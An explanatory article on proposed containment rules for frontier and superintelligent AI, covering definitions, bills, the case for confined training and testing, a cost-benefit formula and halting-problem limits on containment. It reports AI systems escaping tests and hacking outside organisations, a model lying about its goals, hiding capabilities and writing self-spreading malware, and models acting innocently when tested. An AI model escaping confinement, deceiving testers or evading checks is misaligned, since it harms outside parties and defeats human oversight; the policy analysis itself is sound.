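# Containment requirements for work on superintelligent AI, and the private spending behind it

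## What a containment requirement would cover

A containment requirement is a binding rule that lets a company do certain work on artificial intelligence (AI) only in a place the AI system cannot escape. The work stays legal under set conditions, much as biosafety rules let a laboratory study a dangerous virus in a room built to hold it. Supporters want the rule for the most capable AI systems, above all a future superintelligence that would outdo the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The idea is more than thirty years old. A United States Senate bill touched on it in 2025, and legislators gave it much more attention in 2026, after AI systems being tested at several companies broke into the computers of outside organisations.

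### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system might qualify if it proved better theorems than the best mathematicians, wrote better briefs than the best lawyers and planned better campaigns than the best strategists, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can do nothing else. Some writers set a lower bar. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes systems that surpass human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks or could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill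 to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A system might meet the second criterion while failing at much ordinary work. The first is hard to apply because computers have beaten people at single tasks for decades, and a regulator would have to decide when improvement across many tasks becomes too much, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out.

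A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. One example is Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because of its capacity for cyberattacks, as Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts. Because the most capable models change every few months, a law needs a measurable threshold. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets it at 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations spent on training, and the head of a new federal department would adjust the figure each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Anthropic's proposed rules would add a financial test, covering a developer of very large models only if its yearly earnings from AI exceed $500 million or its yearly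 AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. When asked why a program crashes, a chatbot replies with an explanation, while an agent opens the files, edits them and runs the program, repeating this until the crash stops. Agents account for most of the current interest in containment because they act directly on whatever their tools can reach, whereas a system that only writes text affects the world through the people who read it.

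Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company cannot recall copied weights the way it can close a customer's account. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, such as when engineers have an unreleased model write code for its successor. If AI systems take over the work of building more capable successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

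Alignment and containment both address the worry that an AI system may do something nobody wanted. Alignment means making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and society intend. Containment means limiting what the system can reach or affect outside the place where its developer trains and tests it. For example, if the answers to an agent's test problems are on another company's server, an aligned agent would leave the server alone even if it could break in, while a contained agent would have no route to it, whether or not it was aligned. NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, stressed this distinction in January 2026, when he described alignment without enforceable limits as little more than "asking nicely".

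The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan treat alignment and containment as separate layers of one defence. They doubt that alignment is enough on its own, since a system may behave as its developers expect during tests and differently elsewhere. According to Origo's *Négy módszer az ellen, hogy az AI elpusztítsa az emberiséget* (2026), they would therefore also isolate systems from the open internet and keep them under human supervision and live monitoring, so that a dangerous decision is not automatically carried out.

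The ideal form of containment is an escape-proof environment, which the system cannot leave or act beyond without permission. A law could require this ideal or only a list of specific measures. Officials also use the word more loosely. The recommendations that California's governor released in November 2026 call for "risk-containment protocols", and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes these as a way to shut a model down. Containment limits how far a problem can spread before anyone notices it, whereas a shutdown stops the system afterward.

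### Where in a model's life the rule would bind

A frontier model goes through training, internal testing, internal use and release. These stages overlap, since developers test early versions while training continues and often keep training a model after its release.

Training usually begins with a long period in which the model only learns to predict text and has no tools and little opportunity to act. Under a containment requirement, developers would have to protect the unfinished weights during this period and keep some separation between the training computers and other networks. Later, developers give the model tasks and reward it for success, commonly letting it run programs and use a command line. The requirement would apply in full from this stage on, because the model now acts and nobody has yet measured what it can do.

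Internal testing is meant to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. To learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers ask it to attack dummy targets, sometimes with its usual refusals switched off. Because they are deliberately drawing out the most dangerous conduct the model is capable of, containment has to hold during the test. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists 2026 escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which happened during tests.

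During internal use, the model works on the company's own code, data and research. A containment requirement for this stage would specify which systems the model may access and which actions need a person's approval, and would require the company to keep a log. Isolating the model completely would make little sense, because its usefulness depends on what it can access. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a further limit for this stage, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop a more advanced one.

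Once a model is released, customers connect it to their own files and accounts and to the open internet, so it is no longer contained in the strict sense. A containment rule can still set what a developer must show before release. A developer that publishes the weights cannot later withdraw the model.

Some proposals attach their heaviest penalty to deployment. A 2025 Senate bill would prohibit developers from deploying a covered model in interstate or foreign commerce unless they comply with the bill, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill is milder on containment. The U.S. Senate text provides for a federal testing programme that would develop "recommended containment protocols".

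A rule that binds only at release is weak because a model is just as capable before release, perhaps for months. Under such a rule, a developer could lawfully train a model with open access to the internet, test its hacking skills on a badly sealed network and then give it unrestricted access to the company's servers. The check would come too late if the system escaped before release, and would never happen if the developer didn't release the model. Mythos shows that there can be a gap between finishing a model and releasing it widely, and a model that speeds up a company's research is worth having even if no customer ever uses it.

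By the autumn of 2026, several proposals covered models before their public release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Amodei's outline of 30 November includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. California's advisers want independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an audit bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, refers in one definition to a frontier model "made available or used" in commerce. The words "or used" might cover a company's own use of an unreleased model, depending on how a court read "commerce".

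A requirement that binds before training has to rely on a proxy such as computing power, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so it will catch some models that turn out to be harmless. It also requires inspectors to work inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, accepts both drawbacks. It would place federal examiners in the companies to review safeguards while a model is being built, and would have government agencies define graded hazard levels, each with a fixed set of safeguards. These levels would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control. A developer could start under the safeguards for the level it expects and tighten them if tests show more danger than it foresaw.

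### Four aims that people confuse

Keeping the system in is containment proper. The danger comes from the system's own actions, and the safeguards limit and watch those actions.

Protecting a model's weights from spies, criminals and dishonest staff is different from containing the model, and it can fail even if the model does nothing wrong. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. Wiblin, a podcast host, gives no evidence there for his suspicion, but the distinction between theft and containment holds whether or not he is right. Some measures help with both, since a network with no outside connection hampers both outside thieves and an agent trying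 to escape. Others help with only one. Locking up the weights does little to contain an agent that the company has given a login, and even perfect confinement of a model doesn't stop an employee from carrying its weights out on a drive.

Restrictions on users apply to people with lawful access to a model, such as a customer who wants help with a weapon. Developers restrict use through refusals, identity checks and weaker public versions. According to Persuasion, Anthropic's Fable 5 was a scaled-back public version of Mythos, and the Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Neither measure limits what a model may do inside the company that built it.

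Sanders and Casar want to forbid work on superintelligence altogether. Persuasion's essay calls for an international prohibition, arguing that no technical method in sight would keep humans in control of AI systems vastly more capable than they are. Someone who believes that has little use for a containment requirement, which assumes that somebody will build the system. Still, a single bill can combine a ban with containment powers. The Sanders–Casar bill would let a new federal department order dangerous AI systems off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A containment standard that no developer could meet would also amount to a ban.

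### From Vinge to Congress

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rejected confinement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited communication with jailers who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find advice that looked helpful to the jailers but would also let the prisoner escape.

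In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this idea a "leakproof" singularity. People would first create superintelligent systems inside a simulated world and study them there before allowing them any contact with the real one. He conceded that a perfect seal would defeat its purpose, because a system is useful to people only if it affects them, and even watching it lets information out. Containment therefore depends on how much may come out and in what form.

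Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides methods for controlling a system more capable than its makers into two groups. The first, capability control, includes "boxing", which can mean physically confining the system or limiting the information it can send out. It also includes tripwires that shut the system down at signs of danger. The second group consists of methods that shape the system's goals, roughly what people now call alignment. Bostrom regarded capability control as at best a temporary help.

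In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman used "containment" much more broadly, to mean a society's ability to control a technology, limit it and, if necessary, close it down at any stage. The means include law, ownership and culture as well as engineering, and the book applies the word to both AI and synthetic biology. In this sense, a containment requirement is one of many instruments. His January 2026 post returned to a narrower meaning, setting enforceable boundaries on an AI system, which is closer to what a statute can prescribe.

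By December 2026 legislators had taken up containment. When Representative Sara Jacobs and two colleagues released the outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill on 19 November, she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Sanders intends to bring his ban back when the new Congress meets in January. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Meta's AI chief warned in late November that superintelligence "is arriving" (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*), but researchers do not yet agree that any system is superintelligent.

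## Why some want the work confined

The case for confining powerful AI systems early does not depend on anyone having already built a superintelligence. It applies to any system whose developer cannot tell in advance what the system will do, and it has four premises:

1. A capable enough system could do great harm outside the place where its developer trains and tests it.
2. Nobody can yet verify a system's aims before running it.
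3. Testing a system means running it.
4. An escape may be irreversible, because nobody can recall a copied model.

Supporters conclude that confinement must be in place before training and testing, because the system may have been running for months by the time it is released. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the rule because they think confinement costs too much or fails too often.

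### Harm outside the laboratory

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) traces how a superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work back from an accident to the events that had to combine to cause it. In this tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions. Superintelligence must be achievable through recursive self-improvement, and somebody must build a system able to start the process. Containment must fail. People's efforts to give the system safe goals must fail too, the system must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. The first condition is disputed. Barrett and Baum cite Bringsjord and colleagues, who think it far from certain that people could ever build a machine with human-level intelligence, or that such a machine could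 improve itself into a superintelligence.

A system can do serious harm without taking over the world. According to Persuasion, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the American government's classified systems within hours. A system with that skill could plausibly disable a hospital network or a payment system, even if it were mediocre at everything else. This is good evidence for the first premise if "great harm" means severe damage to computer networks, but the premise is still a forecast if it means a global catastrophe.

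*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes building systems that each excel in one field and have little autonomy, instead of more dangerous ones. Suleyman, of Microsoft, expects the specialised systems to be easier to contain and align. His example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*; he says human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most. Such a system has few ways to harm anyone outside medicine. However, the leading developers are mostly building general-purpose models that can write software and operate computers, and the first premise concerns those models.

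### Aims that nobody can verify

An automated training process shapes a model's behavior by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than engineers writing that behavior line by line. Nobody can yet reliably read the model's aims from those numbers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and therefore relies heavily during research on restricting what a model can access and do.

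In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

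Some researchers think present methods work well enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to keep AI systems under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". If they are right, a developer might safely test a new model on an ordinary, well-secured network.

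The best reply to them is that the evidence for their confidence, much of which comes from tests, is weaker than it looks. In *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues, who found that models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave innocently in order to pass. A model that passes might therefore act differently when it detects no test. Success with one generation of models may also not carry over to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why more powerful ones can be built safely.

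People who expect alignment to succeed eventually can also want sealed tests now. Developers improve their methods partly by finding models that misbehave, and they need somewhere to test for this. The 2026 escapes that MeriTalk lists happened while companies were testing models they had trained with current methods, so those methods did not make every model safe to test under the arrangements then in use.

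Another objection is that supporters of confinement assume harmful aims without showing them. Much of the older literature does rely on conceptual arguments. Barrett and Baum describe one such dispute. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, since a machine with the goal of playing good chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. Others have suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative for reasons of their own. Neither side could test its claim, because nobody had a superintelligence to observe.

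There is now some evidence from systems weaker than superintelligence. According to MIRI, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, hid its capabilities and tried to write malware that would spread by itself. These observations show misconduct, but it is harder to show that the model had a lasting goal. Testers deliberately set up situations that bring out bad behaviour, and a model might lie in one of them without pursuing any goal across situations.

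Supporters can answer that they don't need to prove a harmful aim. An agent that aims only for a high score on a test can still break into someone else's computer to get it. And the second premise is about what developers don't know, so it holds even if most models turn out to be harmless. This answer is sound, but if nobody can show that harmful aims are common, they also can't show that a catastrophic escape is likely. The case for an expensive rule then rests on a guess about that probability.

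### What a confined test can reveal

Researchers have to run a dangerous model to question it. Studying the numbers inside it, or testing smaller models and extrapolating, helps but does not replace questioning the finished system. In Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview published in May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked how the builder of a new model would know what it had learned. Old test questions may miss something new, and some of what a model has learned appears only when someone prompts it, so testers have to question it "chunk by chunk". Schmidt thought the task too large for people alone and expected AI systems to do much of the checking.

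A tester could instead run the model without tools, so that it can only answer in text. This mild form of confinement suits questions about knowledge, but it reveals less about what an agent would do with a browser and a command line over several hours. The tester has to provide those tools to measure that.

Training also involves running the model, and once the model is practising with tools, training carries much the same danger as testing. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's tests led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reached a similar conclusion, and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

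However, confinement can make a test less informative. A sealed environment lacks the real customers, websites and accounts that a model will interact with after release, and the model may detect their absence. Barrett and Baum mention an argument by Goertzel and Pitt that connecting an AI system to the world could make it safer in some circumstances. Developers might address this by widening access in steps. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, then more on alignment and other controls as its staff and later its customers start to use a model.

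Those steps assume that each stage teaches the developer something about the next, but the second premise can also be used to argue against confinement. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. If they are right, a model could behave perfectly in its sealed environment for a year and its developer would still not know whether to release it, so confinement would only postpone the decision. The argument for confined testing therefore assumes that tests are too unreliable to justify running a new model in the open but reliable enough to justify releasing it eventually. That assumption is reasonable for today's models, which testers can compare with earlier ones, but harder to defend for a system that understands its testers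 better than they understand it.

### Escapes that nobody can reverse

The fourth premise is true of copied weights. Schmidt pointed out in 2024 that when a company publishes a model's weights, they spread around the world at once, including to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He was describing deliberate publication, but a copy that leaks or escapes would be just as hard to retrieve, because each holder can make more copies and deleting the original doesn't remove them.

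An escape is not always permanent. In the incidents that MeriTalk lists, AI systems reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers. A model can do this while its weights remain on its developer's machines, in which case the developer can switch it off. Even a model that copied itself elsewhere would need a lot of specialised hardware to run at full capability, and the owner of that hardware might notice.

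These facts make an irreversible escape less likely but still possible. Shutting down a model works only if somebody detects the problem in time and controls the machine. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports Schmidt's view that someone must be ready and able to shut down systems that begin to improve themselves. That is good advice for a model in a known data centre, but it doesn't help with a copy whose location is unknown. Shutting down a system also doesn't undo all the damage it has caused, such as the theft of data. The premise is only that an escape *may* be irreversible, which is hard to deny.

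### Who wants confinement, and how much

Suleyman states most clearly that containment should come first. In a November 2025 post, he wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a "reassuring answer" about how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He repeated the point for a wider readership that year in *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*. In January 2026 he wrote on X, "Containment has to come first", as quoted in the news item *Microsoft AI CEO*. LatestLY reported the post on 11 January.

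Suleyman has not set out a detailed rule for sealed training. He told Axios in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that governments should license powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he welcomed a discussion of laws and limits. He also warned that developers of less safe systems might move faster than careful ones, which is a reason to bind every company at once. Suleyman runs one of the companies that such a rule would cover, and his preference for narrow, controllable systems fits the product he sells. Neither fact makes his argument wrong, but his confidence that Microsoft's version will be safer deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

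Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI confinement for many years, is more pessimistic. In *The AI containment problem*, he considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely, and formal results about the limits of containment partly support his doubt. He still recommends a confinement protocol, hoping to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. This makes sense as long as the researchers use the time. If a developer took a few months without incident as proof of safety and built something stronger, confinement would have made matters worse.

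In the 2024 interview, Schmidt predicted that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers housed in army bases, surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns. He was forecasting how governments would behave, not proposing a law to require such sites. He said the machines would be capable of inventing things that governments would not want to give to their own citizens without permission, or to competitors, so the guards would be there chiefly to keep people out. He separately worried about a "runaway agent" gaining access to a weapon, and he mentioned biosafety levels as a model for safety agreements. By March 2025, Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety were warning that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan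 Project'*).

Amodei would make confinement one of several conditions on the work. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants authorities to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that does not meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability. A developer whose safeguards met the standard could then proceed. Anthropic has also begun requiring that its most sensitive models be trained and run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until their new federal agency had written its rules. They accept much of the first two premises but do not trust any developer to hold such a system safely.

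### Weighing the risk against the cost

Whether confinement is worth its cost can be written as a comparison. A government should require it when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance of a catastrophic escape without the rule, r is the share of that chance which the rule removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the rule. The quantities must cover the same period and the same systems. If p is the chance of a catastrophe from one generation of models, C has to be the cost of confining that generation, including the benefits that people lose through delay.

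Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 1 per cent, the rule halves the risk, and the loss would be $10 trillion. The expected benefit is then 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 trillion, or $50 billion. If p is only 0.01 per cent, the benefit falls to $0.5 billion. The table adds a less effective rule, assuming the same loss.

| Chance of catastrophic escape (p) | Benefit if the rule removes half the risk | Benefit if it removes a tenth |
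|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

The rule breaks even when p equals C divided by r × L. If it cost $5 billion and halved the risk, it would pay for itself at any p above 0.1 per cent. Someone who puts p at 1 per cent would expect a benefit of ten times the cost, while someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent would expect only a tenth of the cost.

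Most of the disagreement is about p. People also argue about cost and effectiveness, but a rule that removes 90 per cent of the risk is worth only nine times as much as one that removes 10 per cent, whereas serious people's estimates of p can differ by a factor of hundreds. Barrett and Baum's fault tree helps to explain why. It has six conditions, and moderate disagreements about each one multiply into a much larger disagreement about the result. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because many of the quantities were too uncertain, but invented numbers show the effect. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.6 per cent. At 20 per cent each it is 0.0064 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 53 per cent.

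Published estimates do little to narrow the range. Dalrymple's 5–8 per cent covers extinction from AI by any route, including but not limited to an escape during training or testing. If one-fiftieth of that risk came from such escapes, p would be 0.10 to 0.16 per cent, close to the break-even point in the example, but nobody knows whether a fiftieth is the right share. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the key risks as poorly understood and speculative, and thought a mature science of them could easily take decades. He recommended that companies adopt rough safeguards early and revise them often. A confinement rule that followed this advice would have a review date and change as evidence about p came in.

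The effectiveness of confinement also varies with the system. A weak model is easy to confine, but there is little reason to do so. A superintelligence might justify almost any precaution, but if Yampolskiy is right, r would be close to zero over the long run. Confinement is therefore probably most useful for systems in between, which can do serious damage but cannot reliably escape. The frontier models of 2026 are plausibly in this group.

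The formula seems to be no use for making decisions if L is infinite. Some people regard human extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent every future generation from existing. On that view, any p above zero would justify any cost, and a government could defend shutting down the whole economy by pointing to a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

A very large but finite loss avoids that result. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each, for example, gives a loss L of $80 quadrillion. If the probability p is 0.01 per cent, a rule that halved the risk would be worth $4 trillion, so confinement would be easy to justify. If p is one in a billion, the rule would be worth only $40 million. A large L therefore lowers the probability needed to justify the rule, but supporters still have to give a reason to think p is above that level.

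Confinement might also increase the risk of catastrophe by another route. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and a costly confinement rule could have a milder version of the same effect if it slowed careful developers while others continued. Let q be the chance of an equally bad catastrophe that the rule adds in this way. The condition becomes

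(p × r − q) × L > C.

If q is greater than p × r, the left side is negative and a larger L makes the rule look worse. Suppose confinement removes half of a 1 per cent risk but adds a 0.6 per cent risk from a less careful rival. The rule would then increase the total danger by 0.1 percentage points, even if it cost nothing. If the added risk were only 0.1 per cent, the rule would reduce the danger by 0.4 points. The size of the possible catastrophe, L, is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one applies.

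## Whether an escape-proof environment is possible

A containment rule can reduce risk only to the extent that the environment it requires can contain the AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The proof is sound, but it concerns the prediction of harm and has little bearing on how strong a barrier can be, so it rules out less than the title suggests. A second, non-computational difficulty is that people build AI systems to use their outputs.

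### The halting problem

It is easy to see that a program that counts to ten and then ends will stop, and that one that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to end, will run forever. For many programs it is much harder to tell. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can work out, in finite time, whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed separately in the 1930s that no such procedure can exist.

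The proof starts by assuming that a procedure, H, can determine whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program, G, that reads another program's code and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping at once if the answer is "runs forever". When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about G. The same argument rules out any other candidate for H.

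People can still work out whether particular programs stop. If a program does stop, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. But someone who has only watched a program run for a year cannot rule out that it will stop the next day.

### From stopping to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine by its program, R, and its input, D, which stands for the state of the world. They then imagine two procedures. Harm(R, D) answers TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. Control(R, D) blocks the program when the answer is TRUE and lets it run when the answer is FALSE. The proof that nobody can build a perfect version of Harm has five steps:

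1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so by itself it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. It first runs T on I, and then carries out some action that harms humans.
3. The computer reaches the second instruction only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. TRUE would mean that T stops, and FALSE would mean that T runs forever.
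5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so a perfect Harm cannot exist, and Control cannot work without it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint that builds on this proof, gives an example. A program checks in turn whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it opens a safe, which is the one thing the rules forbid. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify the program as safe, even though anyone can read its few lines of code.

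To extend their result from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that the machine can simulate any other program on any input. They think this is unavoidable in a machine meant to help with problems as open-ended as epidemics, poverty and climate change. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes "the containment algorithm unusable".

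### What the theorem leaves open

In this proof, a machine is "containable" if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. This is an unusual meaning, since a locked room confines a machine whether or not its actions would be harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce their problem by supposing that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly, and then asking whether experts could verify that it was harmless. The theorem therefore bears mainly on the decision to let a system out. It gives reason to doubt that tests will ever deliver certainty about whether a system is harmless, but it does not prove that the system can get out by itself.

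The theorem also concerns all possible programs, but a developer needs to know about only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, made this objection within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers cannot judge every program, but they often establish how a particular one will behave, and they can write it to make this easier. Yampolskiy expects powerful AI systems to escape, but his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the theorem holds "only for arbitrary programs".

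The main disagreement is about whether a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs. CSER thinks not, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and developers could build a system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Exact answers may be available for such systems. Pérez-Acle cites Melo and colleagues, who studied restricted designs with fixed-length inputs. By contrast, a current agent with a command line can write and run almost any program that fits on its computer, and its developer trained the underlying model instead of writing it line by line. CSER's argument shows that people could build a more predictable system, but not that anyone is doing so. CSER also warns that complex systems may remain hard to predict in practice.

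Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. If it has done no harm by that point, it never will, so it is possible in principle to compute whether it will ever do harm. This hardly helps in practice, because a machine with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary laptop has billions of bits.

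Pérez-Acle proves that no method can predict a program's behavior much faster than running it in every case. Suppose a gatekeeper, the procedure that decides which programs may run, has to predict whether a program will misbehave within a time limit. Somebody can write a program that applies the gatekeeper's method to itself and then does the opposite of the prediction. To be right about every program, the gatekeeper needs roughly as long as the time limit, so it does no better than running the program in a closed-off part of a computer and watching. This strengthens the case for confined testing, because in the worst case the only sure way to learn what a program will do in an hour is to run it for an hour.

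A gatekeeper can also be more cautious than Control, which has to let every harmless program run. A gatekeeper that refuses whatever it cannot certify never admits a harmful program, but it turns away some harmless ones. The eBPF verifier, which screens add-on programs for the core of an operating system, already works this way, admitting only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle tested a crude version of this approach on toy machines, using a rule that rejects any machine containing a forbidden action. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Better rules would admit more. However, nobody has an accepted method for certifying frontier models, so a strictly cautious gatekeeper would refuse them all.

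The theorem also matters more when the program is working against the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one that he could classify. He then wrote programs to defeat each of eight gatekeepers. These programs defeated every gatekeeper except the one that used the whole time limit. He describes the obstacle as "adversarial, not typical". A capable AI system looking for a way out would be more like the programs written to defeat a gatekeeper than the random ones, so a good record with ordinary software is weak evidence that the same checks would contain it.

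Having another AI system do the checking does not remove the limit either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the halting argument to an AI system that checks programs for predefined harmful behaviour. Still, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might work, and that the best case would be "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Most regulators would gladly accept an error rate of one in a billion, so the theorem alone is no reason to give up on containment.

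### Isolation and usefulness

Even if an escape-proof environment were possible, Chalmers's objection that a completely sealed system is pointless would still apply. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the point formally, defining a contained machine as one whose workings and answers never leak classified information. Complete imprisonment would mean classifying all information about the real world, and a machine cut off from that information cannot help with any real problem.

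A sealed AI system can still affect the outside world through any output that people act on. If it designs a drug and a chemist makes it, the system has affected the patients who take it. The same is true when an engineer installs code the system wrote.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's suggestion of limiting a confined system to yes-or-no answers, which would convey far less information than ordinary prose. One answer lets the system choose between two messages, and twenty answers let it choose among 2²⁰, or about a million. But this restriction limits only how much detail the system can convey. A single wrong "yes" could do great harm if the question was whether a new reactor design is safe and the builders trusted the answer.

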